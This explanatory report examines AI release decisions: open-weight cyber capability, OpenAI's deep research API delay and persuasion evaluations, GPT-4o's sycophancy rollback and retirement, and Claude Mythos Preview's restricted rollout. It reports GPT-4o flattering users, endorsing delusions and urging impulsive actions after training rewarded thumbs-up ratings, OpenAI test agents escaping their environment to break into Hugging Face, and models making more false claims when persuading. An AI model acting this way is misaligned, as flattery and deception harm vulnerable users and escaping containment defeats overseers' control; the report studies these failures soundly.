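The figures don't show a clear trend, because the tests and models differ. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from a range of six to ten months in 2025, but Epoch AI's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's new range. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, deliberately or not.

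In a recent example, Amazon (2026) launched its open model Ergo on 1 December. On DeepSWE, a common programming benchmark, Ergo scored 74.2 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9, both ahead of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3. On private tasks from Amazon's own businesses, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. Someone who saw only the DeepSWE scores would think open models had caught up with closed ones.

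Measuring the lag in months can also obscure a large difference in capability. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July 2026. TechInformed reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that on another set of 41 tasks, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest closed models averaged 20 such break-ins with their safeguards off. Closed models had improved sharply that April, and AISI warned that its earlier measurements could not be used to predict when open models would catch up.

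### Why companies still publish weights

Companies that publish strong models mostly offer customers independence. Amazon says customers want to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, made K3 available on its own servers on 16 July and scheduled the release of its weights for 27 July, so that companies and governments could customise the model and run it themselves. K3 also cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8 and outranked it in one comparison of text quality. The French company Mistral presents its trillion-weight Large 4 as a European-trained model that organisations can host themselves.

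Mistral staged the release by opening an API preview on 6 October 2026 and announcing that the weights would follow on 27 October, after testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and governments (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). The preview was Mistral's last chance to withhold the weights. Mistral also used the period to improve the model. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three weeks of further training raised its scores in coding and cyber defence. But Mistral had set the publication date before it heard from the testers, so it is doubtful that they could have stopped the release.

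Buyers have good reasons to want independence from providers. AISI, which takes the risks of open weights seriously, notes that they give users a dependable base that no provider can alter or retire, and that some safety research, including its own, requires them. Because developers cannot recall open weights, a dangerous model stays in circulation, but a hospital or laboratory also keeps the model it relies on. Competition from open models is another benefit, though it gives closed developers a motive to exaggerate the danger. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, argued in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that American companies would have little reason to lobby against open models unless they saw them as serious rivals.

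### Attackers and defenders in late 2026

Attackers now use open models. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the weaknesses attackers exploited were not new, and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

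On marginal risk, the NCSC's account is evidence of cheaper, faster and more persistent attacks, but not of new kinds of attack. It doesn't show how much of the rise is due to open weights, because resellers also provide stolen or illicit access to closed models. A developer can close a reseller's accounts once it finds them, but it has no equivalent remedy for a downloaded model. AISI's testers found that safeguards barely impeded their work with the open models. A long simulated attack cost them about $85 with a closed Claude model and, at list prices, an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

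Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. This somewhat weakens the assumption behind the low 2024 estimate of cyber risk. Defenders still have better models, but a lead of six or seven months helps only those who use it to find and fix their weaknesses.

Open models help defenders too. When OpenAI's test agents escaped their environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its methods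 in a week. Both points are sound, but Papadatos's seems stronger for now, because the most exposed organisations were already failing at basic security and are unlikely to set up their own AI defences.

The case for withholding weights is therefore much stronger for some developers than for others. Amazon probably gave attackers little by publishing Ergo, since they could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3. Z.ai had more reason to hesitate in August, when it was about to publish what became the strongest open model for cyberattacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. But anyone who downloads the weights can remove safeguards trained into them, and two weeks gave defenders very little time to prepare.

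## Deep research, 2025: persuasion as a reason to hold back

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers still has to decide whether other people's software may use it. OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports with citations, in ChatGPT on 2 February 2025, at first only for Pro subscribers. It kept the underlying model out of its API for several months while it reconsidered how to assess persuasion, the risk that a model's output changes what people believe or do.

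OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) discusses persuasion at length but gives no reason for leaving the model out of the API. The cost of running the model could have been reason enough. Concern about persuasion may therefore have been a motive for the restriction, but this is not established, and whether it would have been a good motive is a separate question.

### Why an API might matter

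The model was an early version of o3 that OpenAI had trained on browsing tasks, using another model to grade the answers. Given a question, it searches, reads the results, changes direction if it finds something unexpected, and runs code to analyse data. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* presents it as a way to replace hours of searching with a single query.

The argument for keeping a persuasive model out of an API, even when millions of people can already chat with it, is that a program could use the API to work through a list of voters, request a different letter for each one and send the letters without anybody reading them. In ChatGPT, a person types each query and OpenAI caps the number. OpenAI's *deep research のご紹介* (2025), the Japanese version of the launch post, lists the caps set in April 2025 as 5 queries a month for free users, 25 for most paying users and 250 for Pro subscribers.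 A campaign that wanted 10,000 separate reports in a month would have needed 40 Pro accounts.

OpenAI argued in the system card that deep research was "ill-suited to scaled persuasion campaigns". It was slow, used a lot of computing and had low usage limits, and OpenAI expected that anyone running a mass campaign would prefer something cheaper, faster and less wordy. This argument supports a ChatGPT release better than an API release, because OpenAI sets the limits in ChatGPT itself and developers would have wanted higher ones. High cost is also a temporary safeguard. By late April OpenAI had raised the usage limits with the help of a version designed to be cheaper to run.

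A campaign also has little need to run deep research thousands of times, because it can get one well-researched report from ChatGPT and have a cheap model rewrite it in 10,000 ways. The API restriction didn't prevent that, but it did hinder ordinary developers. In the forum thread *Does OpenAI API support the Deep Research model?*, one user wanted to automate the analysis of long technical documents, and another replied that the API offered no equivalent.

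### Three tests, one with human judges

OpenAI tested the model's persuasiveness in three ways before publishing the card.

| Test | Task | Result for deep research |
|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView | Answer an opinion posted on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds | Judges preferred it to a random human reply about 80–90% of the time |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist and talk another model, which has just received $100, into paying | Won a payment in 36% of games |
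| MakeMeSay | Get another model to say a secret codeword without arousing suspicion | Won 24% of games |

These results suggest that deep research added little to what OpenAI's other models could do. All the models in the ChangeMyView test scored in the same range, and o3-mini, which OpenAI had already released, won 62% of the codeword games. But none of the tests measured whether a person changed their mind. In ChangeMyView, human judges rated how persuasive each reply seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. In the other two tests, the target was GPT-4o, and a model giving away imaginary money may not behave like a person with real savings.

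OpenAI acknowledged this gap, writing that real-world persuasion also depends on how people personalise and distribute the content, and that the influence operations it had caught often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence. Tests based on a single reply or a short game don't measure these factors.

OpenAI's internal reviewers rated the model a "medium" persuasion risk. The company's rules at the time allowed it to deploy models rated medium or below once safeguards were in place. The safeguards included training the model to refuse political persuasion tasks and investigating suspected influence operations. If OpenAI withheld the API because of persuasion risk, it was being more careful than its rules required.

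### From a tracked risk to a rule for users

Seven weeks later, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the rules that define which dangerous abilities it tests for and which safeguards each level requires. The earlier version tracked four kinds of risk, including persuasion. The 15 April version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracked three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development.

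According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the framework now covered an ability only if its danger was plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion arguably fails several of these criteria because it isn't new, its damage is usually gradual, and OpenAI had just admitted that its tests missed much of what matters. OpenAI's own explanation for leaving persuasion out was that it already banned the use of its products to manipulate political views and built in safeguards to support the ban.

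Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue, or deal with it through its existing guidelines and usage restrictions. He thought it was not yet clear how this would work in areas like politics. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz was much more critical. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he noted that persuasion was not even on the framework's secondary list of risks to research, and called its inclusion in the earlier version a strength that other laboratories' frameworks lacked.

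A usage rule lets OpenAI close the account of someone it catches running a propaganda campaign. Under the old framework, which tracked persuasion as a risk, OpenAI had to estimate how persuasive a model was before release, and a high enough rating would have blocked the release. The usage rule suits ordinary propaganda fairly well, since so much depends on what the user does with the text. But it doesn't cover a model that uses persuasion for its own ends, such as to influence its auditors, because then there is no user to ban.

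The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models* reports that OpenAI put the deep research versions of o3 and the smaller o4-mini into the API a few months after the launch. By then the framework no longer set a limit on how persuasive a model could be. If worry about persuasion had caused the delay, OpenAI resolved that worry by reclassifying the risk. Meanwhile, other researchers were measuring persuasion on a far larger scale than OpenAI had.

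### Can models persuade?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults chat with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that tried to persuade them. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. This design measures changes of opinion, whereas the 2019 studies of GPT-2 measured whether readers found articles credible.

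The strongest model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved average agreement by about 12 points on the agreement scale, which doesn't mean that 12 people in 100 changed sides. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Tailoring mattered much less than people had feared. The researchers gave models information about each participant, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions their age, party and other details. This added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. That weakens at least the part of the case against an API that rests on sending every voter a different letter. OpenAI couldn't have known this in February, because the researchers published in July.

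Instructing the model to give facts and evidence worked best, ahead of storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values. The average effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. OpenAI's comment that a campaign would want a less wordy model therefore looks doubtful, since giving a lot of information seems to be an advantage in conversation.

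In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by comparing newer models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

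The models did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers limited them to human length and speed. Without those limits, the models wrote 294 words per reply almost at once, while debaters wrote about 54 and took a minute and a half. Deep research can't match that speed in a live conversation, so OpenAI was right that it was too slow to be a good campaign tool. A campaign could still use it beforehand to collect facts for a faster model.

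These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. A campaign that reached people in the last week before a vote would lose less to this decay than one that reached them months earlier.

### Opinions and actions

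A changed opinion matters more if the person acts on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a model raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

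The conditions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Of eight strategies, giving facts about the issue changed opinions most but won the fewest signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The models changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, and won signatures mostly among those who did. A developer that tests only whether a model argues well, as OpenAI did with ChangeMyView, could therefore underestimate how well the model gets people who already agree to act.

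These researchers tested two actions, signing a petition and donating part of a small bonus, and both required little of participants. In the contest with human persuaders, participants could keep a £1 bonus or give some of it to Save the Children, and one model raised more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. When the researchers gave the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, they found no remaining effect. Nobody has shown that a conversation like this changes how people vote.

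### More claims, fewer of them true

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 factual claims the models had made, using another model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were rated accurate. Accuracy fell when models were most persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to argue with facts and 78% of the time otherwise. For GPT-4.5, the figures in one of the experiments were 56% and 70%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

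The false claims seem to be a by-product of this persuasiveness, not its cause. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model told to produce as many facts as possible probably runs out of accurate ones. A charity or political party that does not want to deceive anyone could therefore spread false claims just by asking a model to argue its case as strongly as it can.

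Participants in the contest with the debaters were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so the choice of model matters for misinformation. Deep research compared well with OpenAI's earlier models on accuracy. In OpenAI's test on facts about people, it made things up in 13% of answers, against 30% for GPT-4o, and OpenAI found that some answers marked wrong were correct because the answer key was out of date. Readers can also check deep research's claims, because it searches the web and links to its sources. But the test used plain questions, and GPT-4o's record suggests that accuracy could drop when the task is to win an argument.

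### Do campaigns reach people?

Participants in all of these experiments were paid. In the contest with the debaters, half the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. Hackenburg and colleagues say in all three papers that this kind of engagement may be hard to obtain outside such experiments.

Suppose a campaign invites a million people to discuss a petition with a chatbot, and those who accept respond as the paid participants did.

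| Share who accept | Extra signatures, least effective strategy | Extra signatures, most effective strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 162 | 237 |
| 1% | 1,620 | 2,370 |

Switching to the best strategy increases the number of signatures by less than 50%, while persuading more people to start the conversation increases it tenfold. This comparison uses effects from the petition experiment and invented acceptance rates. A developer that withholds a more persuasive model is addressing the smaller of the two factors.

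The influence operations that developers have found mostly seem to be attempts to reach more people, and they have had little success. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a network that promoted a supposed Israeli think tank with a website of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" favourable to Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts and judged that the campaign had reached fairly small audiences. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* reported that the company had banned accounts, probably from China, that had generated social media comments and images blaming AI data centres for families' electricity bills.

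In both cases the operators used ChatGPT to write posts and comments, static messages that persuade less well than conversation. They also needed things that no language model provides. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that such groups typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and rarely use only one platform. Social networks can therefore sometimes stop a campaign by removing its accounts, whichever model wrote the posts.

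This evidence is biased because developers can report only the operations they catch on their own services. A group that runs an open model on its own machines will not appear in any developer's report. A small audience for one exposed campaign doesn't show that undiscovered campaigns also failed. The methods are also changing. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations have begun to use AI for two-way text conversations with voters, which is much closer to what worked in the experiments.

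### What holding back one product could change

Keeping deep research out of the API for a few months probably didn't change how well models could persuade or how many people campaigns reached, because a close substitute was already on the market. Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent* compared OpenAI's tool with the one Google released under the same name in December 2024. Google's report on the same query was much shallower but still moderately useful, and a propagandist who needs a page of talking points has little use for more depth.

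Open models weaken the case further. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, write at least 12 possible replies at each step of a conversation. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the reply it expected to change the participant's mind most. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method takes some skill and a large set of past conversations, but no developer can restrict a model that someone has made persuasive this way.

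People who run influence operations also seem content with ordinary models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All the influence campaigns among them used its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and none used the more powerful Fable or Mythos. Fable reached the public only in June 2026, so this is weak evidence about what operators would choose if they had longer access to the best models.

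A restriction on one product could do more good if the model were far more persuasive than anything else available, or if the developer used the time to build better tests and detection. OpenAI's card describes no such jump in ability. OpenAI did say it was working on its approach to persuasion, and delaying an API for that purpose does little harm, since a developer can open one at any time. But the delay would have been easier to defend if OpenAI had stated what question the research was meant to answer and what result would keep the API closed.

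An API restriction also does not affect the largest channel for AI persuasion, which is developers' own chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and they start those conversations themselves. Developers of popular chatbots therefore already have the willing audience that outside campaigns struggle to find, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies can decide which positions their models will argue for.

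## GPT-4o, 2025 to 2026: undoing an update and retiring a model

In April 2025 about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and its default model was GPT-4o. OpenAI updated the model on 24 and 25 April, then reversed the update within days because it made GPT-4o flatter people and endorse bad ideas. Over the next ten months OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, brought it back and removed it again. Hardly anyone missed the update, but the removal of GPT-4o itself set off protests in dozens of languages.

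### Six days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they edited the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. This softened the problem quickly because it didn't require changing the model's weights. On Monday they began a rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI published its first explanation on Tuesday.

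The fault was sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty. VentureBeat (2025) described uncritical praise for virtually any idea and support for delusions. OpenAI said the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and acknowledged that this raised safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

### How the model learned to flatter

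In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its Tuesday explanation, OpenAI said only that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called this post "relatively thin". He much preferred the second one, published three days later, which he compared to a good engineering report on an outage.

According to the second post, OpenAI trains the model by giving it a prompt, having it write several answers, scoring them with a set of reward signals and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added newer data.

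A made-up example shows how a reasonable new signal can do damage. A user plans to resign tomorrow and live off a business that has no customers. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on expected thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the candid answer scores higher. If thumbs-up counts for 40% of the total, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.64, and training pushes the model towards it even though nobody asked for flattery.

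OpenAI's early assessment was similarly that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had probably weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

### The warning that lost

Before the launch, OpenAI put the update through its usual checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result in April 2025 |
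|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testers | Staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Small trial with users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it |

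(For its most advanced models OpenAI also runs the tests in its Preparedness Framework, and it has people attack those models and risky new products to find weaknesses.)

The testers' doubts were the only warning, and they were vague. Some testers disliked the change in tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time. No test before launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI therefore asked itself whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions. That question made launch the default and left the doubters to prove their case without any numbers to support it.

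The trial with users was also much weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well. People can enjoy an answer that is bad for them, and a rating given on the spot doesn't reflect what happens when they act on the answer.

A small trial can miss rare harm even if it measures the right thing. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 20,000. A trial with 10,000 people would probably contain no such case, but a launch to 500 million would produce 25,000 of them. The safety tests could have helped, but they mostly focused on users with bad intentions, and a sycophantic model can do harm even when the user and the company mean well.

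### New grounds for blocking a launch

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and changed its process in several ways.

- Staff would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before every launch. Hallucination, deception, unreliability or a bad personality could each block it, even if the evidence was only testers' impressions and the user trial had gone well.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the release process.
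- Some updates would go first to volunteers, who would give direct feedback.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision, and OpenAI would broaden its offline tests and user trials. It would also check more thoroughly whether models followed its Model Spec, the document that sets out how they should behave.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

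The first of these matters most because it removes the rule of thumb that decided the April case. But OpenAI didn't say how many testers have to object, or how strongly. Somebody will dislike the tone of nearly any update, so staff still have to decide which complaints are serious, under the same pressure to ship. A capability threshold is at least fixed in advance. Perhaps nobody can write one for personality, but without one, outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI is keeping its promise.

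OpenAI also concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. It had considered the April update fairly subtle and had not announced it, yet the update reached all ChatGPT users in two days. OpenAI had taken nine months to release the far weaker GPT-2 in full. The company usually argues for early release on the grounds that it learns from real use, and real use did expose the fault over a weekend. Releasing the update to only 1% of users, still five million people a week, would probably have exposed it just as quickly.

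### Removed, restored and retired

OpenAI could undo the April update easily because it had kept the old version and nobody had come to rely on the new one. Retiring GPT-4o itself was harder. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that it had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it.

| Date | What happened to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 became the default and most users lost GPT-4o |
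| Days later | OpenAI brought it back as an option for paying users |
| September 2025 | OpenAI confirmed that it could move sensitive conversations to another model, whichever one the user had picked |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announced the retirement |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o left ChatGPT |
| 17 February 2026 | The API lost the version that had matched the one in ChatGPT |
| 3 April 2026 | Business and education customers lost it in their custom GPTs, chatbots they had set up for their own purposes |

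OpenAI seems not to have expected much trouble in August, when it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration. Within hours, users were posting petitions. OpenAI (2026) later said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

OpenAI justified the final removal by saying that it had made its newer models warmer and easier to customise, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Free users could not choose GPT-4o after August, so if OpenAI counted them, the low percentage is partly a result of that restriction. The service also had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% is still hundreds of thousands of people.

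A fixed version of GPT-4o from November 2024 stayed in the API, and Wu found it still there in August 2026. But most people don't use an API, and the later version they had talked to through 2025 was no longer available. Old chats stayed in ChatGPT and, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, continued with a newer model.

### What the protesters lost

The protesters used the hashtag #keep4o on the social network X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described it as a tool the user's work depended on. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Others had given the model a name and did not accept that a successor could take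 over the role, including one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Wu collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and used a smaller OpenAI model to sort them. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the relationship, 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement, and 11% personalised help or a shared working history. About 2% of all posts with usable text were mainly about switching to something else. In both studies, attachment came up more often than work.

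Many users also objected to how OpenAI had removed the model. In Lai's sample, posts about losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights (28% against 15%). The complaint was fair in August, when people paying for a choice of models lost it overnight. But two weeks' notice in 2026 didn't prevent a second protest, and posting peaked around the February retirement.

These studies are good evidence of why people protested but poor evidence of how many were hurt, because they relied on posts written for an audience and did not follow users' health after the removal. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. Lai also cites earlier research on grief over a chatbot. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, its users reacted as if their companion had died.

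### The case against keeping it

On 26 August 2025, about two weeks after GPT-4o came back, the family of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025) lists claims of wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Fortune (2025) reported the family's allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but let them continue because the company put engagement ahead of safety. On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services.

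In February 2026 a California court assigned twelve cases against OpenAI to one judge in San Francisco. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The request to combine the cases describes eight of them, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, from lawyers for some of the families, says the suits arise from GPT-4o as a product. The April rollback restored an earlier version of the same model, so it doesn't address these claims. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that GPT-4o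 in general was known for its people-pleasing style.

The litigation has grown since the retirement. In July there were about two dozen suits, lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more, and the cases could last for years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By 1 December, the combined proceeding included 33 suits (Focal News, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). In April, a federal judge allowed a separate suit over another death to proceed (Daily Journal, 2026). Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits on 14 October, and many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). No court appears to have decided yet whether GPT-4o caused any of the deaths.

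Among 500 million weekly users, thousands would die by suicide in any year whatever software they used, so a growing number of lawsuits doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. The plaintiffs have to show from the conversations themselves that the model's answers contributed to a death, and they may well succeed in some cases but not in others.

### Was the replacement safer?

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, compared GPT-4o with two other OpenAI models. They wrote 14 conversations about emotionally difficult situations, such as a panic attack or a teenager looking for an AI friend. They ran each conversation five times per model and had an automated judge score the replies from 1 to 10.

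| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

When a minor in one script began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for noticing the crisis, worse than its average, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. Replacing GPT-4o probably made ChatGPT better at recognising danger, but GPT-5-mini gave riskier advice, especially about panic attacks, where it scored 7.64 against GPT-4o's 9.68.

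The empathy result is a less convincing answer to the protesters. Both models scored near the top of the scale, leaving little room to detect a difference. The scripted conversations lasted ten turns, while the users who grieved had months of history with the model. The comparison also used GPT-5-mini, a small model, rather than GPT-5.2, which most ChatGPT users had moved to by January.

### Whom a withdrawal hurts

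The people most at risk from an over-agreeable companion are probably often the ones who suffer most when it is removed. One user in Lai's study credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression. If the user was right, the sudden removal in August took away a support. Even if not, it cut off a fragile person without warning. The abrupt removal was a mistake, and OpenAI could have avoided it by keeping GPT-4o available alongside GPT-5 from the start, instead of restoring it a few days later.

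Keeping GPT-4o for another six months is harder to judge. Moving sensitive conversations to another model was a sensible compromise, since it addressed the dangerous moments while leaving GPT-4o available for everything else. But it interrupted the conversations that attached users valued most, and many of them complained. OpenAI could have ended the dispute over access by publishing the model's weights, but vulnerable users could then have kept using it too.

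OpenAI didn't mention harm to users or the lawsuits in its retirement notice. Elsewhere, the company had said that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o by reducing "unhealthy" emotional reliance, and a member of its technical staff had publicly called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned and said they hoped it would die soon. If safety was part of the reason for the retirement, users had a good claim to be told, because people who think a company is retiring a model to save money have little reason to reconsider how they were using it.

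Lai suggests planning for a model's retirement with archives, optional access to the old version, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. Long optional access is a doubtful remedy for a model that may be harming people, but a few weeks of tapering use, with clear advice on where to find human help, would have few downsides. OpenAI gave its longest transition to business and education customers, who kept GPT-4o in their custom GPTs for seven weeks after everyone else had lost it, though the people who used it for companionship probably needed that time more.

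## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: access for defenders only

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Although it was a general-purpose model, it was exceptionally good at finding software flaws and building exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) rated such models above "all but the most skilled humans" at both. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

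Anthropic gave access only to organisations that would use the model for defence. It named 12 launch partners, including itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic said the programme, Project Glasswing, aimed to secure the world's most critical software before similar models reached people who would misuse them.

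### The case for a head start

A model that can find software flaws for a company that wants to repair them can also find them for a criminal. An attacker can use a flaw the day they find it, but a defender has to write a repair, test it and get users to install it. By convention, people who find flaws give developers 90 days before publishing the details. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers have the advantage at first, even if defenders end up with much better software.

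Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. Withholding the model could therefore only delay wider access to such capabilities, and giving it to defenders was a way to use the delay. Meanwhile, Anthropic would try new safeguards on an upcoming Opus model, which was weaker and would do less damage if they failed.

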